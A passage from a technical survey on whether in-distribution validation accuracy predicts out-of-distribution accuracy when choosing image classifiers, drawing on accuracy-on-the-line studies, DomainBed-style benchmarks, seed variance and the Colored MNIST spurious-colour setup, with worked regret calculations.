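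A classifier trained only on ID data is independent of Δ if the shift is random. Pretraining can break this independence and lift models above the line, because the extra data may contain information about Δ. A spurious feature can also break it, but in a way that hurts OOD accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of correlation shift. If the link between colour and label reverses, for example, the shift works against a feature that helps every model classify ID data, which a random draw from 100,000 dimensions would almost never do.

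It also assumes equal noise in every direction. Suppose the ID data have a covariance matrix Σ with unequal variances, and the shift adds noise of variance s² everywhere. The noise variance that a classifier faces then grows by the factor

1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ),

which differs between classifiers. One that puts large weights on directions in which the ID data hardly vary can have excellent ID accuracy and suffer badly from the added noise. If the added noise is proportional to Σ, the factor is the same for every classifier and the line returns. This is what the two noise experiments on CIFAR-10 tested, and the rise from 0.44 to 0.93 is better evidence for the theory than the proof itself, which covers only linear classifiers on invented data.

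### Which images the better models get wrong

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line without assuming Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They observe that models tend to fail on the same images, and they assume that a stronger model rarely misclassifies an image that a weaker model gets right. Among 66 ImageNet models, the share of images that only the weaker model got right was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

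This isn't enough, because a large shift could still favour any model. Mania and Sra therefore also require that, for any three models, each pattern of right and wrong answers (such as "only the first is right") has a similar probability under both distributions. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, these probabilities changed by factors between 0.69 and 1.38, apart from a small constant.

Together, the two conditions push the models' accuracies towards a line. For example, three models might have ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%, with no model failing on an image that a weaker one gets right. Under a shift of the size just described, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If the three models made their errors independently, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies to 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6%, reversing the order of the two weaker models.

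Real models fit the line far more closely than this guarantee requires. None of the 66 models was more than about one point from the line on the probit scale. Mania and Sra say the excellent fit may be partly luck, and they don't know why models are so similar to each other.

Their conditions also show why close candidates can switch order. Suppose model B beats model A by one point on ImageNet, because B alone is right on 5% of images and A alone on 4%. If B's share is multiplied by 0.69 and A's by 1.38, B alone is right on 3.5% of the new images and A alone on 5.5%, so B is two points worse. With a ten-point lead (14% against 4%), the same changes leave 9.7% against 5.5%, and B stays ahead. Those factors are the extremes, but for 95% of the patterns, the probability stayed between 1 and 1.25 times its original value, give or take half a point. Within that range, B would at worst end up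 one point behind A in the first example.

### From the line to the choice of a model

Miller and colleagues write that, where the line holds, choosing the best model for the shifted data reduces to choosing the best one on ID data, and they call for more research. This is true for models exactly on the line, but for models near it, whether the best ID model is also the best on the shifted data depends on how large the scatter is relative to the differences between the candidates.

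Assume that OOD accuracy rises one point for every point of ID accuracy, with a random scatter of 1 point (standard deviation) around the line. If the pool is spread evenly from 20% to 95% ID accuracy, the standard deviation of ID accuracy is 75/√12 = 21.7 points, and

R² = 21.7² / (21.7² + 1²) = 0.998,

about as high as the best fits in the study. For two models whose ID accuracies differ by g points, the chance that the better one on ID data is also better on the shifted data is Φ(g/√2):

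| Difference in ID accuracy | Chance that the order holds on shifted data |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 56% |
| 1 point | 76% |
| 3 points | 98% |
| 10 points | almost 100% |

If the five finalists have ID accuracies of 94.0, 94.2, 94.4, 94.6 and 94.8%, the one with the highest ID accuracy is the best of the five on the shifted data only about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for a random pick. So even when R² is nearly perfect, ID accuracy can rank the finalists not much better than chance.

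The expected regret is still only about 0.8 points, against 1.2 for a random pick among the five, because all five are close to the same point on the line. The regret depends on the size of the scatter, which R² over a wide pool hardly reflects. With a scatter of 4 points, R² would still be 0.97, but the expected regret among the same five models would be about 4.3 points.

An assumed scatter of 1 point is realistic. Shi and colleagues fitted 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of both. When they predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy from two ID test sets, R² was 0.997 and the average error was 0.93 points. With one ID test set, the average errors on three shifted test sets ranged from 1.07 to 2.41 points, although R² was at least 0.978. ImageNet-V2 seems to have less scatter, since the largest deviation Mania and Sra found there was one point.

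Some of the measured scatter is also sampling noise. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10.2 test set has 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points at 85% accuracy, though part of that noise is common to all models. The real differences between finalists on such re-collected test sets may therefore be well under a point, in which case a team that picked the model with the highest ID accuracy would lose little OOD accuracy.

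### Later studies of the line

Several later studies support the idea that a model's design affects its OOD accuracy mostly through its ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on images with gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for their higher ID accuracy.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found a similar regularity in language models. They compared loss on general web text with loss on the correct answers to test questions across more than 6,000 checkpoints. The two losses follow a smooth curve (a shifted power law). Changing the pretraining data moved the models to a clearly different curve, while model size, optimizer settings and context length had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing the transformer Llama with Mamba, which has a very different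 architecture, made only a slight difference. Models with the same pretraining data and similar loss on web text should therefore do about equally well on the test questions. The study compares losses on text and tasks instead of accuracies on matched ID and OOD test sets, so it is more an analogue of the image results than a replication.

Ranking models by in-distribution accuracy remains difficult when the pool mixes kinds of training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 ordinary ImageNet models with 39 vision-language models, which learn from images and text. The vision-language models were often better on shifted data despite similar or lower ImageNet accuracy, so one line didn't fit both groups. The severity of a model's ImageNet mistakes was a better predictor, and models with milder mistakes tended to have higher OOD accuracy in both groups. Confusing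 an ostrich with another bird, for example, counts as a milder mistake than confusing it with a lion.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the share of ID accuracy that each of 326 ImageNet models kept on five shifted datasets. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, raised this share but lowered ID accuracy. Training only the last layer of a self-supervised network (one pretrained without labels) also raised the share, but these models did worse than ordinary supervised ones on most other measures. A model that keeps a larger share of its ID accuracy can still have lower OOD accuracy, so these results don't by themselves show that selecting by validation accuracy would pick the wrong model.

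Two studies from 2026 concern models that are almost tied on ID data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. In two model families, larger models scored only 0.014 and 0.026 higher than smaller ones on familiar kinds of experiment, but 0.104 and 0.172 higher on new kinds. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did on the new ones. Validation selection would probably have correctly picked a large model, but the differences on familiar experiments were so small that a little noise could have reversed them.

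*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compares DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, with a linear model on fake news detection. The transformer had a near-perfect ID score and was still slightly ahead on articles from a different period. On articles from a different domain, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 61%, compared with 95% for the linear model. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that the same ID ranking can hold under one shift and fail badly under another.

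A team with unlabelled target data can partly check whether its models' accuracies follow a line. Two networks agree on an image if they predict the same class, so measuring agreement requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, where accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks usually follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The team at the third hospital could run its fifty networks on that hospital's unlabelled X-rays and see whether their agreement rates follow a line. A line would be encouraging, but it wouldn't rank the finalists, and a rising trend over a whole benchmark can hide falling trends within parts of it. The method also needs networks that differ enough from each other. For fine-tuned foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data), *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*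 (2024) found that, among copies of one pretrained model, only those fine-tuned from different random final layers reliably showed the pattern. Sets of models with different pretraining data could also show it.

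## Fine-tuned image models on 172 pairs of datasets: four different patterns

Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on most of the shifts they tested, but several of their target sets either repeated the original data collection or were corrupted copies of the original data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) covered a much wider range of image datasets. ID and OOD accuracy tended to rise together there too, but the trend was clear on only some pairs of datasets.

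### How the study built its pairs

The 36 datasets fall into ten tasks, and the datasets within a task share the same classes. Five tasks also appear in DomainBed: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and TerraIncognita. A sixth, SVIRO, contains synthetic images of the interiors of ten car models. The other four tasks, FMoW, iWildCam, Camelyon17 and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), come from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts.

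In the first six tasks, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one domain, unlike in DomainBed, and tested it on every other domain, so the four PACS domains give 12 pairs. Each WILDS task gives one pair. SVIRO accounts for 90 of the 172 pairs.

The nine architectures include convolutional networks, transformers and "mixers", which replace convolution and attention with simpler layers. All start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For each architecture, the study varied:

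- the learning rate (0.0005 or 0.00005)
- the number of passes through the data (10 or 100)
- the augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images (the standard kind or one of two stronger ones)
- the part that was trained (the whole network or only its last layer)
- the amount of data (all of it, 100 images per class or 10 per class)

That makes 72 settings per architecture and training set, and over 31,000 networks in all. The researchers chose the learning rates and training lengths through a wider search on three of the datasets, keeping values that included the best ones for every architecture. The pool therefore has fewer very poor candidates than Miller and colleagues' pool, which included learning rates of up to 10, although some of its networks still failed to converge.

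### The four patterns

For networks fine-tuned on DomainNet's clip art and tested on its sketches, OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy. A team choosing a model can therefore expect the candidate with the highest ID accuracy to be at or near the top on the sketches. Some of the study's other rising trends are curved, but ID accuracy ranks models just as well in those cases.

The plot for PACS sketches and photographs is nearly vertical because the networks have very similar ID accuracy on sketches but widely varying accuracy on photographs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain that this underspecification arises when several features in the training data are each enough for high ID accuracy but only some are reliable on the target. Choosing by ID accuracy is then close to choosing at random.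 If 20 such candidates have OOD accuracies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected regret is about 5 × 1.87 = 9.4 points. To do better, the team needs something besides ID accuracy, such as extra labels or an architecture that suits the task.

Networks fine-tuned on DomainNet's infographics and tested on quick drawings differ in ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies form a flat line near zero. Regret is small because no model in the pool does well on the drawings. The team shouldn't deploy any of these models, but it can't tell that from their ID accuracy.

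For models trained on TerraIncognita camera location 46 and tested on location 38, the points form a cloud, with both accuracies varying and almost no relation between them. This is arguably more misleading than the vertical line, because the validation set appears to separate the candidates. A team would probably trust a five-point lead in ID accuracy, even though on this pair it is almost no evidence of better OOD accuracy.

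The pattern depends mostly on the task. Nearly all pairs in Office-Home and DomainNet show a clear rising trend, as do FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1. SVIRO and Camelyon17 are almost entirely vertical. PACS and VLCS have some rising and some vertical pairs, while TerraIncognita has only flat lines and clouds. Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the 172 pairs therefore have a clear rising trend. SVIRO makes up more than half of the pairs, so it may be fairer to count tasks. Five of the ten tasks mostly show rising trends. The patterns have no numerical definition, so the boundaries between them are loose. In the appendix, Wenzel and colleagues describe all DomainNet pairs as having a clear relationship, including the one they use as an example of a flat line.

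This closely matches the DomainBed results, where ERM's regret was also low on Office-Home and DomainNet and high on TerraIncognita. The low regret on Office-Home in DomainBed's tables could have been because the candidates were all alike. In this study, the Office-Home networks differ a lot and ID accuracy ranks them well. But this pool is more varied than DomainBed's, so the same may not be true of DomainBed's candidates.

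The size of the accuracy drop predicts the pattern poorly. The average accuracy of DeiT, a transformer, falls from 68.4% ID to 29.7% OOD on DomainNet, where trends mostly rise, and from 98.6% to 78.1% on SVIRO, where they are mostly vertical. Across all tasks, Wenzel and colleagues found no clear relation between the relative drop and how well ID error predicts OOD error. Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift, from rising lines under mild shifts to flat ones under extreme shifts. They call this ordering informal, and the DomainNet and SVIRO figures don't fit it well if the drop in accuracy measures the size of the shift.

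### ID accuracy compared with other measures

Wenzel and colleagues compared how well several measures, not just accuracy, predict OOD error when a team has data from only one source. For each pair of datasets, they computed Spearman's coefficient between each measure and OOD error, then averaged the coefficients so that every task counted equally. Pooling the networks from all pairs would have been misleading, because easy datasets have low in-distribution and OOD errors and hard ones have high errors, which creates a trend even if there is none within any pair.

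ID error predicted OOD error best, with an average coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.44 for error on artificially corrupted (for example, blurred or noisy) copies of the ID images. The two measures are themselves correlated (0.68), so the researchers also checked whether the corrupted images add anything. They fitted a line predicting OOD error from ID error and correlated each measure with the residuals. For corrupted images the coefficient was 0.01, so testing on them added almost no information about OOD performance beyond what ID accuracy provided.

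Log-likelihood and error on adversarial images were weaker predictors and also added little. Calibration, how well a network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, didn't consistently predict OOD accuracy. The correlation was strongly positive on TerraIncognita and strongly negative on FMoW.

A factor analysis, which explains many measurements using a few hidden quantities, gives a similar result. One factor accounts for most of the variation in accuracy on ID, corrupted and adversarial images. A separate factor appears almost only in the OOD measures, so even extensive testing on altered ID images would probably not capture it.

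The pretrained network's original ImageNet accuracy was more useful and was among the strongest remaining predictors after the adjustment for ID error. This partly supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conjecture that ImageNet accuracy largely determines target accuracy. However, a team can't use ImageNet accuracy to choose between two learning rates for the same pretrained network.

Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted OOD accuracy better than anything measured on ID data, and it provided information beyond ID accuracy. For a network trained on PACS sketches and meant for photographs, this measure is the average accuracy on cartoons and art paintings. Wenzel and colleagues call selecting models this way the most reliable procedure of those they considered. The WILDS tasks have only one target set each, so this result comes from the other six tasks.

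This need not conflict with DomainBed, where leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did worse than validation selection on several datasets. Holding out a domain in DomainBed means removing it from the training data. Here, each network trained on a single domain, so the other domains could be used for testing without reducing the training data. The X-ray team could train at one hospital and test at the other, but it would lose half its sources of training data. A labelled set from a fourth hospital that is too small to be worth training on would suit this method better.

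ID accuracy is not always the best single-dataset measure. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that networks trained with different hyperparameters can have similar ID accuracy but drastically different OOD performance. When the shift changed the classes, the geometry of the networks' internal features on ID data predicted OOD performance consistently, while ID accuracy correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently. On corrupted images with unchanged classes, ID accuracy was usually the strongest predictor. All the shifts in the 172-pair study keep the classes fixed, which may be part of why ID accuracy performed best there.

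### Does the advice follow from the data?

Wenzel and colleagues saw no plot in which OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, and conclude that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy for maximizing OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues reply that such studies missed falling trends because they sampled a biased selection of models. Even if no falling trends exist, that would only suggest that selecting a model by validation accuracy should on average do no worse than picking one at random, not that the selected model will be close to the best.

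Being the best predictor of those tested doesn't guarantee low regret either. For normally distributed accuracies, a Spearman coefficient of 0.49 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.51. With 20 candidates and a standard deviation of 4 points in OOD accuracy, the expected regret is

(1 − 0.51) × 4 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 points,

compared with 7.5 for a random pick. So validation selection achieves only about half of the possible gain.

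The correlation also varies a lot around its average of 0.49. If half the tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average would be about the same, but the expected regret would be 0.4 points on the first half and 7.1 on the second. The four patterns suggest that the tasks are closer to this split than to a moderate correlation everywhere, so a team that assumes a correlation of 0.49 for its own task will probably overestimate or underestimate it.

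There is better evidence for the advice in the study's appendix, which lists the average ID and OOD errors of each architecture on each task, after choosing hyperparameters on ID validation data. This is enough to calculate what a team would lose by picking the architecture with the highest average ID accuracy:

| Task | Usual pattern | Spearman, nine architectures | Regret | Expected regret of a random pick |
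|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | rising | 0.83 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Office-Home | rising | 0.97 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| FMoW | rising | 0.98 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| iWildCam | rising | 0.68 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| RxRx1 | rising | 1.00 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| PACS | rising or vertical | 0.33 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| VLCS | rising or vertical | 0.73 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| SVIRO | vertical | 0.85 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Camelyon17 | vertical | 0.82 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
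| TerraIncognita | flat or cloud | 0.75 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

The average regret is 0.5 points, compared with 5.1 for a random pick, and the two largest regrets are no bigger than their standard errors. ID accuracy was therefore a very good guide for choosing an architecture, even on tasks where the individual plots seem to show no useful trend.

However, these are averages over many networks, and for six of the tasks also over many pairs of datasets. On SVIRO, each architecture's score combines ten training sets with nine targets each, which removes most of the noise and reveals a relationship that a team with one training set and one target could easily miss. The table also doesn't cover the choice among learning rates or augmentations, because those had already been chosen using ID validation.

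The low regret is also due in large part to two strong transformers, DeiT and Swin. One of them has the highest average ID accuracy on every task, and both usually do well on the target. ID accuracy can rank the other architectures poorly. On PACS, DenseNet's ID accuracy is 0.2 points higher than that of the standard vision transformer (ViT), but its accuracy on the target domains is 10.8 points lower.

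A vertical line might only mean that the ID test is too easy, in which case a harder test from the same source could separate the good networks from the bad. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this, because the same networks should then do best on every target, but the order looked largely random from one pair to the next. The order is much less random on the task averages, where Swin is among the top two on the target data in nine of the ten tasks. So part of the spread along a vertical line may well be a general difference in quality that an easy ID test is too coarse to detect.

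That would make a larger or harder validation set worth trying, but it wouldn't help with the part of the spread that really changes from target to target. A vertical plot gives no reason to prefer a network with 99.2% ID accuracy to one with 98.8%. On a validation set of 500 images, that difference is two images. If the second network did clearly better on a held-out shifted dataset, the study's comparison of measures would support choosing it.

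## Many runs of the same training recipe: weak rankings on PACS and TerraIncognita

Most teams settle on one architecture early, then train it many times with different seeds and hyperparameters. The resulting networks tend to have almost the same ID accuracy. Experiments on PACS and TerraIncognita suggest that validation accuracy only weakly predicts how these networks rank out of distribution, although measurement noise probably explains some of the apparent weakness.

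### Six runs for each target

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM six times for each target domain in five DomainBed datasets. All runs used the same learning rate and batch size but differed in seed, dropout rate, weight decay and the random split of the training domains into training and validation data.

For PACS and TerraIncognita, they computed the Spearman correlation between validation and target accuracy across all the runs at each step of training. They plot the results without giving a summary number for each target domain, and describe the correlations as poor, meaning "not consistently close to 1". They conclude that validation accuracy is not a reliable way to choose one network from several independent runs.

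Six runs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the true correlation were 0.8, 95% of samples of six runs would give values between about 0 and 0.98. Repeating the calculation at later steps adds little because it uses the same six runs. The plots are therefore good evidence against a near-perfect ranking, but they can't show whether the ranking is useless or fairly good.

The choice of run matters a lot on some targets and hardly at all on others. The table gives the runs' average target accuracy and its standard error. If the standard errors were computed from all six runs, multiplying them by √6 gives the standard deviation across runs. Assuming accuracies are normally distributed, the best of six runs is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which is the expected regret of picking a run at random.

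| Target | Average accuracy | Standard error | Standard deviation of single runs | Expected regret of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, art | 86.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 80.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| PACS, photographs | 94.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PACS, sketches | 76.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| TerraIncognita, location 100 | 52.9 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| TerraIncognita, location 38 | 43.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
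| TerraIncognita, location 43 | 56.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 40.2 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

Arpit and colleagues also correlated validation and target accuracy over the checkpoints of single runs on TerraIncognita. The average Spearman coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary weights, and between 0.52 and 0.90 for weights averaged over the course of training. With averaged weights, both accuracies change more smoothly during training, so they are more likely to rise together. These correlations measure how well validation accuracy indicates when to stop a run, not how well it compares finished runs. Validation accuracy ranked finished runs poorly even with averaged weights.

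A team that can't rank its runs can combine them instead. Averaging the outputs of the six ordinary networks raised accuracy from 84.4 to 87.6 on PACS and from 48.3 to 49.2 on TerraIncognita. Combining the networks with averaged weights gave 88.6 and 52.3. Combining six networks takes six times as much computation for each prediction as using one, and it doesn't always beat the average single run. At location 38, the six ordinary networks scored 42.6 together but averaged 43.3 individually.

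### Hundreds of runs for each optimizer

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained far larger pools, more than 20,000 models in total. They compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. These included momentum SGD, which follows a running average of recent gradients, and Adam, which also adjusts the step size separately for each weight. For each optimizer, they ran an automated search for hyperparameters that gave high ID validation accuracy.

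They report the average OOD accuracy of the ten networks with the best validation accuracy, and of ten networks chosen by the oracle:

| Dataset and target | Networks, momentum / Adam | Momentum, by validation | Momentum, by oracle | Adam, by validation | Adam, by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, art | 200 / 412 | 85.6 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 200 / 324 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
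| Office-Home, art | 200 / 699 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| TerraIncognita, location 100 | 200 / 202 | 44.7 | 56.1 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 515 / 1,137 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

As in DomainBed, selecting by validation accuracy sacrifices almost no out-of-distribution accuracy on DomainNet but a great deal on TerraIncognita. The exact differences are unreliable because the paper's tables are not fully consistent. For plain SGD at location 100, the oracle's ten networks average 52.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6, but another table lists a single SGD network at 63.2, which is too high to be one of those ten. The true gaps may therefore be larger.

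Validation accuracy was still useful on PACS. Naganuma and colleagues also averaged the OOD accuracy of all networks in the highest ten-point band of ID accuracy. This average was 78.6% for momentum SGD and 70.9% for Adam, which is seven and more than eleven points below the averages for the ten networks with the best validation accuracy. So even within this band, higher validation accuracy went with much higher OOD accuracy. On TerraIncognita, the ten networks with the best validation accuracy beat the band's average by only 2.4 points for momentum SGD and 1.1 for Adam.

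PACS shows what the paper calls "increasing returns". Near the top of the ID range, each further point of ID accuracy comes with a larger gain in OOD accuracy. Careful tuning can therefore be worthwhile there, but a small error in measured ID accuracy also matters more.

The limits of validation accuracy are clearest when networks are nearly tied on it. In a smaller comparison on PACS, momentum SGD and Adam had average ID accuracies of 96.79% and 96.78%, but OOD accuracies of 87.0% and 83.9%. The 0.01-point gap in ID accuracy was too small to guide the choice of optimizer. Changing only the seed can change OOD accuracy more than switching optimizers did. Three Adam runs with different seeds reached 81.2%, 87.1% and 85.7% on the art paintings, while three momentum runs stayed between 86.5% and 87.7%. The advantage of momentum SGD may not carry over to other architectures, since it shrank to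 0.2 points with a vision transformer.

### Selecting for stable features as well as accuracy

Another measurement on the training domains might separate the leading candidates when validation accuracy can't. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested one on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. For each of the 12 targets, they trained 200 ResNet-50 networks with ERM and four other methods, varying the penalty, learning rate and training length and running each setting five times. The networks for each target vary more than repeated runs of one method would, but they share the same architecture and data.

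Their rule picks the network with the highest value of

ID validation accuracy − r₀ · V,

where V measures how much the network's internal features vary between training domains. To compute it, they take images of the same class from two domains and compare the distributions of each feature's values. They keep the largest difference over all classes and pairs of domains, then average over the features. The weight r₀ is the standard deviation of validation accuracy divided by that of V, calculated among networks within ten points of the best validation accuracy. Neither term can therefore dominate just because of its scale.

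The reasoning is that if a feature already differs between photographs and cartoons of dogs, it will probably differ again in sketches. This holds only for features that help distinguish the classes. Among about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home, some uninformative ones hardly varied between the training domains but varied a lot once the target domain was included.

| Dataset | OOD accuracy, chosen by validation | OOD accuracy, chosen by the combined rule | Largest gain on one target |
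|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9 | 86.6 | 3.5 (art) |
| Office-Home | 67.1 | 68.1 | 3.9 (art) |
| VLCS | 75.7 | 76.3 | 2.2 (LabelMe) |

The combined rule chose a better network on nine targets, the same network on two and a worse one on Office-Home's clip art. The average gain was 1.1 points, and more than half of the total gain came from the two art targets. Each rule chose only one network per target, and seeds alone can produce differences of this size. But leaving out the two ties, nine or more wins out of ten would happen only about 1% of the time if the rules were equally good and the targets independent, so the improvement is probably real.

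The pool for Office-Home's art domain contained a network with test accuracy 3.9 points higher than that of the network with the best validation accuracy, so the regret of selecting by validation accuracy was at least 3.9 points there, apart from test noise. Ye, Xie and colleagues don't report the best network in each pool, so the full regret could be much larger.

### A narrow band on a tight line

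These results are compatible with the strong linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy that Miller and colleagues found when they varied hyperparameters, because repeated runs of a sensible recipe cover only a tiny part of the accuracy range of the models they compared. In the small PACS comparison, the standard deviation of ID accuracy was 0.9 points for momentum SGD and 0.4 for Adam.

Suppose OOD accuracy rises one point for each point of ID accuracy, with a scatter of 3 points around the line. This is about the OOD spread of the ten Adam networks with the best validation accuracy on PACS (3.1). In a pool spread evenly between 20% and 95% ID accuracy, R² would be 0.98. In a pool with an ID standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation would be

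r = 0.5 / √(0.5² + 3²) = 0.16.

With increasing returns of three points OOD for every ID point, it would be 0.45.

Accuracy also varies much more on TerraIncognita. Among the ten momentum networks with the best validation accuracy, the standard deviation at location 100 was 9.2 points. Wenzel and colleagues found clouds or flat lines on this dataset even in a pool with widely varying training settings, so a narrow range of ID accuracy can't fully explain the weak ranking there.

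### How much could be noise?

PACS has 9,991 images, so a fifth of three average-sized domains is about 1,500 validation images. At 96.8% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.968 × 0.032 / 1500) = 0.0045,

or 0.45 points. If the true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, attenuation alone reduces a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.67. The six runs of Arpit and colleagues are especially exposed to this, because each had its own validation split, so the runs didn't share the same noise. For the Adam runs on PACS, the measured spread of 0.4 points is no larger than the noise expected from independent validation sets, so the validation ranking could be almost entirely random.

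Noise could therefore account for much of the weak ranking on PACS, but it is a less plausible explanation on TerraIncognita. Half a point of error in ID accuracy could mask a 9-point spread in OOD accuracy only if OOD accuracy rose by about 18 points for every point of ID accuracy, and these studies give no evidence of such a steep relationship.

A bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), gives a cleaner test with many more runs. Liu trained 400 small networks with identical hyperparameters on each of three synthetic datasets. The Pearson correlation between validation and OOD accuracy was 0.37, 0.37 and 0.31, with a sampling error of only about 0.05. Calibration error averaged over the training domains predicted OOD accuracy much better, with correlations of −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70. The training domains therefore contained information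 about OOD performance that validation accuracy missed. The networks had only a handful of neurons and the data at most 14 features, so the results may not hold for large image models.

### Recent results with pretrained models

Results from 2026 are similar, though they mostly compare checkpoints instead of independent runs. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, among checkpoints within half a point of a run's best validation accuracy, validation accuracy was almost unrelated to target accuracy. The average Spearman coefficient was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on TerraIncognita.

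*PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) describes a deepfake detector built on OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP model. The checkpoints selected for the best validation accuracy scored 98.4% on validation images and 88.9% on a separate test set. A version with averaged weights ranked last on validation, at 97.7%, but scored 94.8% on the test set. The selected checkpoints still caught nearly all the fakes, but they flagged 1,143 real images as fake, compared with 275 for the averaged version.

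*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) covers medical imaging methods that also train on unlabelled target data. In one transfer between two collections of brain scans, performance on labelled source data ranked the checkpoints of one method moderately well, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.57. When the researchers pooled several methods, the coefficient fell to −0.04. A likely reason is that the methods differ in target accuracy at the same source accuracy, as momentum SGD and Adam did on PACS. Range restriction can't explain the drop, because pooling normally widens the range. A team could therefore use validation accuracy to tune each method, but would need other evidence to choose between them.

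## Colored MNIST and Waterbirds: reversals built into the data

Choosing among near-tied runs by validation accuracy can be little better than choosing at random. On Colored MNIST and Waterbirds it can be much worse, because both datasets were designed so that the label correlates with a feature that improves accuracy on the training data but reduces it on the target data.

### The arithmetic of Colored MNIST

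The task in Colored MNIST is to tell whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. First, 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so even a model that classifies shapes perfectly matches the label on only 75% of images. Each digit is then coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other (85% on average), but on only 10% in the target domain.

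Suppose a model follows colour on a random share w of the images and reads the shape perfectly on the rest. Its accuracies, in percent, are

ID accuracy = 85w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 10w

OOD accuracy = 10w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 65w.

| Share of images on which the model follows colour | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 77.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 42.5 |
| 0.75 | 82.5 | 26.3 |
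| 1 | 85 | 10 |

OOD accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in ID accuracy. The Spearman coefficient is −1, so selecting by validation accuracy yields the worst of the five models OOD, with a regret of 65 points. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of 32.5 points.

When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right more often in both training domains, so the best possible ID classifier always follows colour. A better network doesn't change this, since even perfect shape recognition gives only 75% accuracy on the validation set. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on the features of large pretrained models. With the largest CLIP model they tried, average accuracy was 98.4% on PACS but 52.5% over the three Colored MNIST domains, about the same as a small network trained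 with ERM (51.5%).

The formulas also show that the ranking reverses when colour is more reliable than shape in the training data and less reliable than shape in the target. This can happen even if the correlation between colour and label keeps its sign. If colour agreed with the label on 60% of target images, OOD accuracy would be 75 − 15w, and the order would still be exactly reversed, though with a regret of 15 points instead of 65.

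Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) varied these quantities one at a time in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, selecting models on the training domains. When colour matched the label on the usual 85% of training images, target accuracy dropped markedly once they flipped more than 15% of the labels, the point where shape becomes less reliable than colour. With the usual 25% of labels flipped, target accuracy recovered once colour disagreed with the label on more than 25% of training images. Both thresholds match the formulas.

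### Models that also differ in skill

Real networks don't all read shape equally well. Let a be a model's accuracy on the images where it uses shape, from 50 for guessing to 75 for perfect reading. Then

ID accuracy = 85w + a(1 − w)

OOD accuracy = 10w + a(1 − w).

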